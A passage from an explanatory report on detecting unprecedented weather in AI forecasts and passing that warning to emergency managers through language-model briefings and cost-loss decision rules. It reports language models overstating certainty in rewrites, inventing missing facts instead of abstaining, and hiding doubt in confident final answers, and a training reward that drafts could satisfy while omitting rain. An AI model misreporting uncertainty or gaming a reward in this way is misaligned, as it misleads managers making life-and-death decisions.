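The resulting range contains the true temperature at least 90 percent of the time if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds for any forecasting model and any distribution of errors.

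Weather errors are not exchangeable, because they vary with the season, persist from day to day and shift with the climate. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the guarantee also fails when new cases come more often from a difficult group. Suppose 5 percent of past days were extreme, and the ranges contained the outcome on 93 percent of ordinary days but only 33 percent of extreme ones, or 90 percent of days overall. In a month when half the days are extreme, the ranges would contain the outcome on only 63 percent of days.

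Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, tested eight ways of building uncertainty ranges on three years of global temperature forecasts. When methods treated each location separately, their ranges contained the actual temperature close to 90 percent of the time on average, but the misses clustered. With one standard method and forecasts five days ahead, a location that had missed the day before had a 39 percent chance of missing again, compared with 11 percent after Mariya shuffled the order of the days. Most of the excess variation in misses came from days with large errors across much of the globe. Using the season and recent errors to predict those days improved the overall score by at most 0.6 percent.

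Online versions adjust as errors arrive. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, widen or narrow an ensemble's range by a padding c. In a simplified form, the update after each verified forecast is

new c = old c + η(miss − 0.1)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and η sets how fast the padding adjusts. One miss widens the padding as much as nine successes narrow it, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10 percent.

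Asch and colleagues tested this approach on forecasts from 2022 to 2024 by three models that use AI: GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM. Overall, the corrected ranges reached almost exactly the intended coverage. On days above the 95th percentile for the place and date, the original ranges did worse than usual. The correction helped with extreme heat, but only slightly with extreme rain. The guarantee covers the whole series of forecasts, not a subset chosen for being extreme. A miss in a five-day forecast can also be detected only five days later, so the correction cannot help with the first unprecedented storm.

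These ranges are a weak novelty signal. In the simplest version, their width is the same every day, however unusual the input. Conformal methods are more useful for setting another detector's threshold. Ranking a day's distance score against scores from past days limits the false alarm rate if the days are exchangeable, but it doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar days the detector will catch.

### Physical checks and disturbed starting states

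A weather service can also check whether a forecast is physically possible, but a plausible map is not enough to establish this. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) started FourCastNetv2, a successor to FourCastNet, from random numbers scaled to resemble ERA5's values. By 84 hours into the forecast, the model was producing smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure and most other variables.

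The problem was visible in two variables. Surface pressure remained largely random, and relative humidity included negative values. A range check would have caught the negative humidity values. Comparing surface pressure with sea-level pressure would probably have exposed the pressure fault, because the two are related through the height of the ground.

The researchers also added noise to data on the real atmosphere before Hurricane Florence in 2018. Noise of up to 10 percent of each variable's standard deviation hardly affected the storm's predicted track. Even at 50 percent, the track usually kept its general direction. The predicted storm was too weak at every noise level, including zero. But noise that shifted a variable's average made the forecast nonsense within a few steps, possibly because the network standardizes its inputs with fixed averages. Checking the averages of the starting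 data would catch such a shift before the forecast begins.

Evidence that conditions are unlike the training data may fade as a forecast progresses. *WIND* (2026) reports that AI models started from a warmer atmosphere drift back towards the climate of their training data. A detector that examined only the tenth day of a forecast could therefore miss an anomaly that was obvious in the starting state.

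A starting state can also be unfamiliar because of its data source rather than the weather, since weather services often start models trained on ERA5 from a different analysis. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that even modest differences from the training data can degrade a forecast. An upgrade to the analysis system might set off a novelty alarm in ordinary weather, so the service should recalculate what counts as normal after each upgrade.

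Physical checks are good at finding corrupted data and broken computations. They are much less useful for detecting unprecedented weather, because a real record storm obeys the laws of physics, and a forecast that underestimates its strength may too. Some checks also reject useful forecasts. For example, both good and bad cyclone forecasts from FourCastNet violated gradient-wind balance.

### Disagreement with physics-based forecasts

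Physics-based models provide a comparison that depends less on the AI model's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the equations of atmospheric motion do not change when a value passes the previous record.

To use the comparison as an alarm, a service would run both models from the same analysis and choose a quantity that matters, such as the largest 24-hour rainfall within 100 kilometres of a city. It would have to remove constant biases, since a model with a finer grid usually produces higher local peaks. It would then compare the difference between the forecasts with past differences for the same season and lead time, and might raise an alarm when the difference is among the largest 1 percent.

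The two models can still both be wrong. GraphCast and ECMWF's physics-based model both predicted too little rain for Henan. Measured against the operational analysis, GraphCast missed 60 percent of 2020's heat records two days ahead, and ECMWF's HRES missed 32 percent. Both models would have missed 19 percent of the records if their misses were independent, or 32 percent if GraphCast missed every record that HRES missed. For the records both missed, the two forecasts might have agreed closely.

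Disagreement between the models also does not show which one is wrong. The DeepMind model was right about the track of Hurricane Isaias, and most of HRES's heat-record forecasts in 2020 were false alarms when checked against ERA5. A large difference is therefore a reason to investigate, not to switch automatically to the physics-based forecast. Weather services that archive both kinds of forecast could measure how often large disagreements came before large errors.

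### No detector for every kind of novelty

When new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, some machine learning methods are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance as data accumulate. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no such general guarantee exists for detecting unfamiliar data.

Detection is difficult when familiar and unfamiliar conditions overlap. A warm, humid day can occur in both the old climate and a new one, so a system may not be able to tell from a single day which climate produced it. Even without overlap, detection can be impossible because the training data contain no unfamiliar examples. For a common type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable when there is no overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that we should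 not expect one algorithm to work in every situation.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar general result but finds that detection can succeed in more cases under a weaker definition of learning. Detection is still possible in many practical settings if its designers make suitable assumptions about what unfamiliar cases will look like. A weather service should therefore state which kinds of unfamiliar conditions its detector covers, such as stronger cyclones or unusual combinations of rain and soil moisture, and test each one.

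### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong forecast

A detector may correctly identify unfamiliar conditions when the forecast is good, or correctly find nothing unusual when the forecast is bad:

| Conditions | Useful forecast | Badly wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Most ordinary days | Henan, 2021: the large-scale pattern occurs on one or two days in an average summer, but the official forecast was far too low |
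| Unfamiliar | Dubai, 2024: the moisture flow exceeded anything in the local training data, but GraphCast gave useful warning eight days ahead | Hurricane Lee, 2023: FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones kept the storm too weak |

GenCast also produced a useful forecast of the record July 2022 heatwave in London. An alarm that flagged every forecast of a local record as unreliable would have wrongly cast doubt on it.

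The same change in conditions can also harm some models far more than others. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The drop in conformal coverage ranged from under 1 percent to over 70 percent. Standard tests flagged a change in the data for all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with the size of the drop (0.19 at most). Each model's reliance on its most important input was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. By analogy, a flood model that depends mainly on one rain gauge may deserve particular suspicion, though the study did not test weather or flood models.

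A service has to compare past novelty scores with past forecast errors to learn how much error to expect at a given score. Raonić and colleagues did this with about 64 test cases with known outcomes, fitting a curve that converts the joint density into an expected error. A weather service could fit a similar curve to its archive, but it would have few or no cases at the most extreme scores, where it would need the curve most.

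## How do language models advising emergency managers handle a case without precedent?

A novelty signal helps only if it reaches the person who makes the decision. That person may read a language model's summary instead of the detector's score or the ensemble behind a forecast. The summary can leave out the signal even when the detector worked.

### What language models do in emergency management

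In October 2026 a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet", a narrow stream of damaging wind that meteorologists know mainly from storms outside the tropics. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that the graphic was inaccurate and that the manager had made it with a chatbot to draw attention to the county's risk. Most emergency management agencies do not let employees use generative AI, but experts believe its use is already widespread.

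Official adoption is at an earlier stage. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,179 AI products that could support the work of US emergency managers. More than 40 percent were general-purpose products with no emergency-specific features. The report cites 2025 surveys in which only 11 percent of state and local offices had their own AI resource, while 79 percent of state agencies wanted AI or machine learning that they were not yet using. Employees who use a chatbot unofficially don't receive novelty signals, because nobody has connected the chatbot to a system that computes them.

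Current projects range from sorting information to recommending actions. Texas A&M Stories' *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) describes a system that filters and categorises disaster, weather and humanitarian reports for emergency staff. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's CrisisChat answers residents' questions in ordinary language and recommends shelters during floods, considering the whole shelter system instead of sending everyone to the nearest one. A University of Texas team has built a bot for emergency messages in several languages, though Texas Connect (2025) reports that it struggled with regional variations. In China, the Fenghe service already turns AI forecasts into advice.

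Small offices have the most to gain from AI assistance. StateScoop's *Aspen Digital initiative aims to bring practical AI tools to emergency management* reports that local departments often have only one or two staff, and describes hopes that AI assistants will draft plans, review grants and support exercises. But an office that small is unlikely to have anyone who can check an AI summary against the full forecast.

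### When the forecast arrives as one number

A language model has only the information about today's forecast that its input contains. On the morning of the Zhengzhou flood, a language model given only the official forecast and the station's past measurements would have reported that no record rainfall was coming, however well it reasoned, because it would not have had the regional weather model's run that predicted far more rain.

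If a familiar situation and an unfamiliar one produce the same input, a language model cannot tell them apart, however well it reasons. For example, a briefing that gives only a predicted pressure of 980 hPa reads the same whether the forecast is correct and the storm is a moderate hurricane, or the forecast is wrong and the storm is a Category 5.

A language model's training text may include the fact that most AI weather models were trained on ERA5. But the language model cannot determine how many comparable storms ERA5 contains, or how far today's conditions are from the closest one, unless it can search the archive or receives the results from a program that has searched it.

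Even if the input includes some measure of uncertainty, the language model may have no incentive to pass it on. Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *AFDBench*, trained a small language model to draft the discussions that US National Weather Service forecasters publish with their forecasts. For each draft, the model received a single six-hour forecast from Google's WeatherNext 2, including rainfall and the spread of the ensemble. The researchers then measured how faithfully the draft used this input by averaging three checks:

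- whether any number in the text was close to the forecast temperature
- whether the correct wind direction appeared
- whether the text correctly described the pressure as high or low

Training raised the average score from 0.881 to 0.940. But a draft could score the maximum of 1.0 without mentioning rain, even if the forecast total was far beyond the local record. If the forecast temperature was 68 °F, a draft could pass the first check by mentioning gusts of 67 miles per hour. The rewards used in training also did not depend on rainfall totals or ensemble spread. Singh and colleagues intend the system to produce drafts for a meteorologist to edit, so the meteorologist would have to notice that rain was missing.

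### The nearest past disaster

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An emergency office might use it to find the relevant plan or a report on a similar flood. In a common version, a program converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, q and d, and ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

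similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The program then passes the highest-ranked documents, perhaps the top three, to the language model. Unless the designers set a minimum score, the search always returns three documents, however poor the match. The language model often receives only the text, without the scores that would help it distinguish an excellent precedent from a poor one.

Suppose someone in Zhengzhou had asked a language model that retrieves similar documents how to prepare for 400 millimetres of rain. The top result might have been a report on the city's storm of July 1978, which brought 189.4 millimetres, less than half that amount. Such systems compare documents using embeddings, lists of numbers that often represent a document's topic better than the size of the quantities in it.

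Psychologists call it anchoring when people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just read. A language model that bases its advice on a retrieved report can produce the same result. It is unclear how strong this effect is in disaster advice, but a simple partial remedy is for the system to show the size of the past event next to today's forecast and state the ratio between them.

Retrieval can also help with an unprecedented event if the collection covers a wide enough area. A report on Henan's great storm of August 1975 would have been a much better guide than anything in the city's own files. Finding such a report, the documentary equivalent of translocation, requires a search that gives more weight to the size of the storm than to the name of the city.

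### How rewriting changes a caveat

The clearest evidence on lost caveats comes from science and medicine. For *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rewrite single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. Some prompts asked for a paraphrase, others for a version suited to a newspaper or a patient. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. In one example, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for an abnormality, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

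Across five small or older models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, between 12.5 and 75 percent of rewrites changed the certainty, depending on the model and the task. Most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. Larger models had the problem too:

| Model | News rewrites that raised certainty | News rewrites that lowered it | Medical paraphrases that raised it | Medical paraphrases that lowered it |
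|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15 percent | 31 percent | 16 percent | 3 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 percent | 24 percent | 17 percent | 10 percent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 percent | 20 percent | 16 percent | 3 percent |

These figures include slight changes, and people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The judging model matched the consensus of 129 human annotators better than the average annotator did, so it is a reasonable but noisy measure.

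Rewording can damage a warning that a case is unprecedented, whether it raises or lowers the certainty. If "rainfall may reach 200 millimetres" becomes "rainfall will reach 200 millimetres", the manager loses a reason to prepare for more. Changing "these conditions lie outside the model's training data" to "conditions may be somewhat unusual" weakens the warning. GPT-5.4's tendency to lower certainty when it rewrites news therefore doesn't prevent this damage.

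Briefings often pass through several organizations, for example from a national weather service to a province, a city and a metro operator. Belem and colleagues simulated such a chain by having each model paraphrase its own output five times. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of medical sentences that had become more certain than the original rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five. If each rewrite had carried an independent 20 percent risk, the share would have reached 67 percent, so some sentences seem less prone to this change than others. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first rewrite.

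When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64 to 42 percent. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but many individual sentences were still wrong.

The rates were lower for whole documents, at 15 to 25 percent of the claims in academic abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of the sentences in medical reports. These percentages cover only claims that the researchers could match to a counterpart in the new text, so they don't count caveats that a summary left out. Omission is probably the greater danger for a novelty signal, because the signal is often a separate sentence that a summary can drop and still read fluently.

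The wording of a caveat may affect whether it stays in a summary. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos mainly lost conversational expressions of doubt and largely kept formal ones. If the same is true of summaries of weather briefings, a forecaster's remark that "I've never seen a map like this" is more likely to be lost than a formal statement that the forecast exceeds the record.

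### Do language models say when they cannot answer?

If nothing warns a language model that a case is unprecedented, it would have to detect on its own that it lacks the information to judge. A model may then decline to give a definite answer, or give a partial answer with a clear caveat. Researchers call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models for it on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when a question called for it.

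An unprecedented forecast most resembles the category the researchers call underspecified context, in which the model could answer the question if it had one more piece of information. They created such questions by deleting necessary facts from mathematics and science problems. Models often invented the missing facts and then answered confidently. A model preparing a briefing would make a similar mistake if it assumed that a forecast of 400 millimetres was within the range of the weather model's training data because nothing in the input said otherwise.

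The models in that test, among them GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. They almost always declined to answer one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but almost never declined when they should have on one set of medical questions with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly any better at abstaining than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from.

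The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models have some internal representation that a problem is unsolvable but don't state this in their answers. A service could search the working for signs of doubt, but when Kirichenko and colleagues took these signs into account, they wrongly classed more answerable questions as abstentions. A system prompt describing when not to answer worked better, raising abstention recall without significantly increasing false abstentions.

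*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that when language models put known probabilities into words, they chose their wording fairly consistently, but it did not match the numbers well. They were worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was than at describing how likely an event was. A signal that a case is unprecedented is mostly a statement about the prediction's uncertainty, since it concerns how far to trust the forecast.

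Performance on disaster tasks can also depend on the language of the people who need the message. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), every model failed badly on Ganda and Tigrinya, two African languages. A correct English warning could therefore still be mistranslated. Jensen and colleagues see a continuing need to fund research on whether language models can effectively support emergency management at all.

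### Who should decide that a case is new?

One possible design leaves the judgement to the language model. Its main appeal is that a model with access to construction records and staff reports could connect the forecast to things that no weather archive contains, such as a new metro extension or a leak in a tunnel.

Supporters also argue that language models can use general knowledge to reason about events that no local dataset contains. *What Will Happen Next* (2026) makes this case for large models that generate possible courses of an emergency. Because past emergencies are scarce, it uses the models' broad knowledge to explore variations and adds separate steps to check the facts and the logic. It reports accurate results on its own benchmark.

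This is good evidence that language models can help planners imagine events outside their experience, but weaker evidence that the models can recognise a real one. Someone who asks for unprecedented scenarios has already judged the past to be an inadequate guide. Models can also misapply general knowledge, and the sting-jet graphic shows how convincing the result can be to someone who wants to warn the public. A model may also appear to recognise a past disaster as exceptional only because its training data included accounts of it.

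Alternatively, a program with access to the training data can compute the flag beforehand, and the language model can be required to pass it on. Developers can then test the program separately from the model's text. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026) proposes a related approach for future work, which is to give a language model a short scorecard of precomputed values instead of raw forecast fields. The model would have less material to process, and readers could check its statements against the scorecard. These benefits are still untested.

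An upstream flag covers only the kinds of novelty that its designers anticipated, and the language model can misstate a correct flag. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* concludes that supplying better statistics does not by itself correct how models put them into words. A safer design has ordinary software copy the flag into the briefing word for word, outside the language model's text, and block any briefing without it. That software must also work offline, because Jensen and colleagues found that most of the AI products stop working when the internet connection fails.

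The two designs can work together if the language model may add warnings but never remove them. Suppose an upstream detector catches 70 percent of unprecedented events and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary days. If the language model catches 40 percent of the events that the detector misses, the combined system catches 82 percent. But if the language model also wrongly flags 10 percent of the remaining ordinary days, false alarms over a 120-day rainy season rise from 6 to about 17. A service could limit this increase by first sending the language model's additional warnings to a forecaster, along with the report or construction record that prompted each one.

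## What should the signal say, and what should managers do with it?

A novelty signal matters only if it can change a decision, such as whether to stop trains, open a shelter or move a village, so its content should be based on that decision. Meteorologists have analysed such decisions since the 1960s with the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of protection with the harm it prevents.

### The cost-loss rule

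Suppose a metro line runs past a low-lying rail yard. Stopping the trains for a day has a cost C of $1 million. If the yard floods while trains are running, the city suffers a loss L of $20 million that a closure would have prevented. If the probability of such a flood is p, the expected loss from running the trains is pL, and the city should stop them when

pL > C, or p > C/L

Here the threshold C/L is 5 percent. If the forecast gives a 2 percent chance of a flood, the expected loss from running the trains is $400,000, so they should run.

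A city that follows this rule will often stop its trains when no flood comes. On days when a calibrated forecast gives exactly 5 percent, 19 out of 20 closures are unnecessary. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows that if warnings catch a share H of all floods, acting on them is cheaper than never acting only when the number of warnings per flood is below H divided by C/L. For this metro, acting on warnings that catch half of all floods saves money as long as there are fewer than ten warnings per flood.

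The rule is harder to apply when the protective action can itself kill people. Houston's mayor did not order an evacuation before Hurricane Harvey in 2017. *Experts Refuse to Second-Guess Decision Not to Evacuate Houston* (Claims Journal, 2017) reports that he defended this by pointing to Hurricane Rita in 2005, when about 3 million people left the area and problems with the evacuation were blamed for many of the more than 100 deaths. A manager in that position is unsure of C as well as p.

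### When the range crosses the threshold

Now the novelty signal appears, and forecasters conclude that the chance of a flood at the yard could be from 1 to 15 percent. The expected loss from running the trains is then between $200,000 and $3 million. A closure costs $1 million, so under the cost-loss rule managers would run the trains at the low end of the range and stop them at the high end.

One response is to choose weights for the two ends of the range and minimise expected loss as before. With equal weights the average probability is 8 percent, and the trains should stop. They should stop whenever the upper end gets more than about 29 percent of the weight. Only the average matters for this calculation, so if the signal had widened the range evenly around 2 percent, the trains would still run, however uncertain the forecasters felt. A signal that gives the size of the uncertainty but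 not its direction may therefore not help with the decision.

Other rules don't require a manager to choose weights. One compares each action's worst expected loss. Another compares each action's largest regret, which is the most its expected loss could exceed that of the better action at the same probability. The strictest rule ignores probability and compares the worst outcomes. The table applies each rule to a range of 1 to 15 percent, and the last column gives the choice for a range of 1 to 8 percent.

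| Rule | Stop the trains | Run the trains | Choice at 1–15 percent | Choice at 1–8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, equal weights | $1 million | $1.6 million | Stop | Run |
| Worst expected loss | $1 million | $3 million | Stop | Stop |
| Largest regret | $0.8 million | $2 million | Stop | Run |
| Worst outcome | $1 million | $20 million | Stop | Stop |

The worst-outcome rule would stop the trains every day, because a flood is always possible. Comparing worst expected losses is more reasonable, but the decision depends entirely on the top of the range, the number forecasters know least about. They could base it on independent models and on past errors in unusual weather, but with so few comparable days, they will have to set it partly by judgement. A forecaster who feared blame for a missed flood could raise the top from 4 to 6 percent and so close the metro.

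Stephenson's work gives one good reason to lean towards caution anyway. In an example with one dangerous day a month and a cost-loss ratio of 10 percent, average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8 percent of the harmless days. The best rate for limiting the loss in an unusually bad month was 23 percent. A city that would go bankrupt from a single $20 million loss therefore has more reason to accept the extra false alarms than one that could absorb such a loss every few years.

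Managers may also have time to find out more. With equal weights on 1 and 15 percent, learning which was right before the first train left would cut the expected loss from $1 million to $600,000. A call to the duty forecaster could therefore be worth up to $400,000.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Many actions don't require the city to settle on a rule. Posting a crew at the yard with authority to halt trains might cost $20,000 and prevent $4 million of the loss, which gives a threshold of 0.5 percent. The whole range is above that, so the city should send the crew, and should have done so when the forecast was 2 percent. If closing every school and business has a threshold of 25 percent, the whole range is below it, and the city should not close them. In this example, the novelty signal can change only decisions with thresholds between 2 and 15 percent, and a city can list those before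 the rainy season.

It can then agree on a trigger for each one. For example, trains might stop if the signal is on and the upper end of the range exceeds 10 percent. In April, with no storm approaching, people can argue about costs and agree who has the authority to give the order. Zhengzhou had not settled that question when its red alerts went unheeded.

Some governments already link alerts to responses. Caixin reports that under a 2018 regulation, Beijing's city government can declare its highest level of emergency response when meteorologists issue a red alert, and that Guangdong and Zhejiang have similar rules. Six days after the Zhengzhou flood, China's National Development and Reform Commission told cities to start their highest-level response immediately in extreme weather and other abnormal conditions. Unless "abnormal" is defined, someone still has to decide during the storm whether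 conditions qualify.

A forecast-based trigger worked during Harvey. An evacuation order for more than 200,000 people in Fort Bend County, Texas, depended on the forecast crest of the Brazos River at Richmond, according to *August/September 2017 Hurricane Harvey* (2018), the National Weather Service's official assessment of its own performance. County officials held several calls with forecasters about the crest and the forecasters' confidence in it. The officials later praised the forecast's quality.

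Fixed triggers can fail in the conditions a novelty signal is meant to detect. If a river model's forecasts level off at 60 millimetres a day, as one network's did in tests with extreme rain, a trigger set at 80 will never go off. Every trigger that depends on an AI forecast needs a backup that does not, such as a gauge reading or water in a tunnel. Triggers also have to leave enough time to act. Emergency managers in large cities told the National Weather Service's assessors that they often decide on evacuations more than 48 hours before tropical-storm winds arrive, before official watches are issued.

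### The better model depends on the price of protection

Managers with different thresholds may need different forecasts. Suppose two models are tested on 100 days, 10 of them dangerously hot. The first gives 17 warnings and catches 8 of the hot days. The second gives 9 warnings and catches 6. If acting on a warning costs a city C and each missed hot day costs it L, a city that acts on every warning pays 17C + 2L with the first model and 9C + 4L with the second. The first is cheaper if C is less than a quarter of L, and the second is cheaper if C is more than a quarter of L.

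*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value Of Weather Forecasts Under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real forecasts. It compares ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with its physics-based model, HRES, using five-day forecasts of temperature and wind from March 2024 to March 2025. In some cities in Southern Europe, HRES was worth more when protection was cheap because it caught more of the extremes, while AIFS was worth more when protection was expensive because it gave fewer false alarms. The better model also depended on the city and on whether the forecast was for temperature or wind.

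The ranking often changed when Olivetti and colleagues added a penalty for losses that compound after repeated misses, or for trust lost after repeated false alarms. The study covers one year and by default counted the top tenth of values as extreme, according to the accompanying documentation (World Bank, 2026). Its results are therefore evidence about hot or windy days that a city sees every year, not record-breaking days. But HRES and GraphCast showed a similar trade-off on the wind records of 2020.

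AIFS also gave considerably fewer false alarms in five-day winter temperature forecasts shown by ECMWF (2026). However, in one cold spell in central Europe in January 2026, both models forecast extremes that were too mild, so neither would have been a safe choice for someone protecting water pipes, whatever the cost.

Managers with low thresholds have a particular reason to want ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that a deterministic AI forecast for the next day had value only for users with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89. The metro's ratio of 0.05 is just below the first range and well inside the second. These results are again for values in the most extreme tenth, and the useful range shifts lower for rarer events. At very low ratios, even probabilistic forecasts may add little.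 The models tested in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) provided little or no value for rain and wind when protection cost less than 1 percent of the loss. It may be better to take such cheap precautions routinely each season, regardless of the forecast.

A better forecast can also make no difference. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) compared an AI model with a physics-based one in a simulated heat-protection task. With the trigger at 36 °C, the two models led to identical costs in much of central Europe because temperatures there were too low to trigger action.

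### What the signal should contain

These decisions require four pieces of information. The first is which quantity lies outside the data and by how much. A manager can compare 210 millimetres with a drain's capacity but cannot act on a novelty score of 0.93. The message should also give the local record and the limit of the model's training data separately.

Second, the signal should include the direction in which the model tends to err. Deterministic AI models tend to forecast record-breaking events too rarely and too mildly, but a service should measure its own model's error. It should group past cases by what the model forecast, not by what happened, to avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

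The message should then give the independent forecasts separately, since an average would hide a lone warning like the one before the Zhengzhou flood. Finally, it should name the action that is now due, who must decide on the next one, and by when. For the metro, the result might read:

> Tuesday 18:00: The AI model forecasts 210 mm of rain in the 24 hours from 06:00 on Wednesday, which would break the city's record of 185 mm since 1951. The flood plan now requires staff in the control centre and a crew at the Line 2 yard. The metro director must decide by 05:00 whether to run trains past the yard. If the director has not decided by then, the trains stop. The wettest day for this region in the AI model's training data had 160 mm. When the model has forecast more than 100 mm, more rain has fallen than it forecast in two cases out of three. The regional physics-based model forecasts 380 mm,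 centred 20 km west of the city, and the global one forecasts 140 mm. The yard's flood wall protects against up to 300 mm of rain. The AI ensemble gives a 2 percent chance of more, but forecasters put the chance between 1 and 15 percent because these conditions are outside its training data.

By contrast, someone who reads "AI forecast: 210 mm, low confidence" could think the rain will probably be lighter than forecast, when the model's past errors suggest it will be heavier. The same label could describe an ordinary shower whose timing is unclear. The message also leaves out the 380 mm run and doesn't give anyone a task. After Harvey, the National Weather Service's assessment recommended labels of low, medium and high confidence. These may help someone compare one day with another, but they are not enough for a case without precedent.

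The sample belongs in the briefing, since at about 160 words it is long for a text message. During Harvey, government partners relied almost exclusively on email briefings, conference calls and other direct contact with forecasters, and made little use of the official text and graphical products for local offices. Templates written in advance would also help. Bittle reports that most emergency managers are not very good at writing alerts quickly, and tend to use jargon and leave out information.

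### "Beyond anything experienced"

Hurricane Harvey is the best-known case of a weather service telling the public that an event had no precedent. At 12:44 p.m. Eastern on 27 August 2017 (Leaf, 2017, *Harvey*), the National Weather Service tweeted: "This event is unprecedented & all impacts are unknown & beyond anything experienced." The tweet also told people to follow officials' orders. By then, more than two feet of rain had fallen on Houston, and the Houston forecast office had issued its first flash flood emergency about 14 hours earlier.

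The description was accurate. Claims Journal's *National Weather Service Staff Said Harvey Was Unprecedented* (2017) reports record rainfall at 31 of the 46 gauges that the local office monitors. But "all impacts are unknown" is a poor model for a novelty signal, because forecasters knew a great deal about the impacts. Their rainfall forecasts had passed 20 inches (about 500 millimetres) on 24 August and later reached 50 inches. The highest total was 60.58 inches. On 25 August, two days before the worst flooding, they had also put much of the Houston area in the highest category of flash-flood risk. NOAA describes this as a first for an outlook that far ahead.

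The National Weather Service's assessment highlights another tweet that the media found extremely helpful: "The breadth and intensity of this rainfall are beyond anything experienced before." The tweet also said that catastrophic flooding was under way and would continue for days. Both tweets announced something new, but only this one specified which quantity was unprecedented and what would follow.

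Nobody has shown that either wording changed what people did. The assessors interviewed 28 residents in areas with severe impacts, too few to represent the region. About half had heard that the flooding would break records or be worse than anything they had known. A minority evacuated, while almost all bought food, water or batteries so they could stay. Staying may have been the right choice in a city without an evacuation order.

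Calling a flood "unprecedented" does not tell people how far the water will spread or how high it will rise, as one interview shows. Residents of a riverside mobile home park believed they were safe because their homes stood on blocks higher than past floods, and they did not realise how far a few extra feet of water would spread. When they evacuated, they left most of their belongings behind, and many lost everything. The interviewee also thought language was a barrier, since many residents were not native English speakers. These families needed a message in their own language saying that water would reach the park and rise above the blocks.

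A study of flood warnings described by PreventionWeb supports this. Some people hesitated to act without a concrete example of what a risk meant, and people said forecasts for their own town motivated them. Managers have no past flood to cite for an unprecedented event, but they can use a map or a familiar building to show where the water would reach.

### Numbers and words

Probabilities should appear as numbers, at least for managers. "Unlikely" could describe both 2 and 15 percent, and the metro would make opposite decisions at those two probabilities. In experiments on the wording of climate reports, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers interpreted phrases such as "very unlikely" as less extreme than intended, and that printing the numerical range next to the phrase helped.

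During Harvey, the emergency manager of Fayette County, Texas, found probabilistic river forecasts extremely useful when deciding whom to evacuate in La Grange. The National Weather Service's assessment of the storm also found that many of its partners wanted probabilistic forecasts, especially of rain, before the official watches and warnings. It recommended that uncertain flood forecasts convey the range of possible outcomes, not just the most likely one.

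A range such as 1 to 15 percent takes more explaining than a single probability. A busy reader may remember only one end, or take the middle as the forecast. Putting the range next to the plan's decision threshold can reduce this risk, as in "between 1 and 15 percent; the plan requires a decision above 5 percent."

### False alarms and trust

Because rare disasters are worth acting on even at low probabilities, most alarms about them will be false even if the system works perfectly. People may then stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the metro's staff ignored half of all orders to stop trains, and the preparations still cost $1 million each time, an order would prevent only $10 million of expected loss when a flood came, so the flood probability needed to justify an order would double to 10 percent.

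During Harvey, the six forecast offices in the main impact area issued 232 tornado warnings, and 90 percent were false alarms, compared with a national average of 72 percent that year. Some emergency managers told the assessors that they tuned the warnings out, and some turned off their notifications. Others, along with members of the public, valued the constant warnings because they kept people awake and alert. The Houston area did have 23 confirmed tornadoes in three days.

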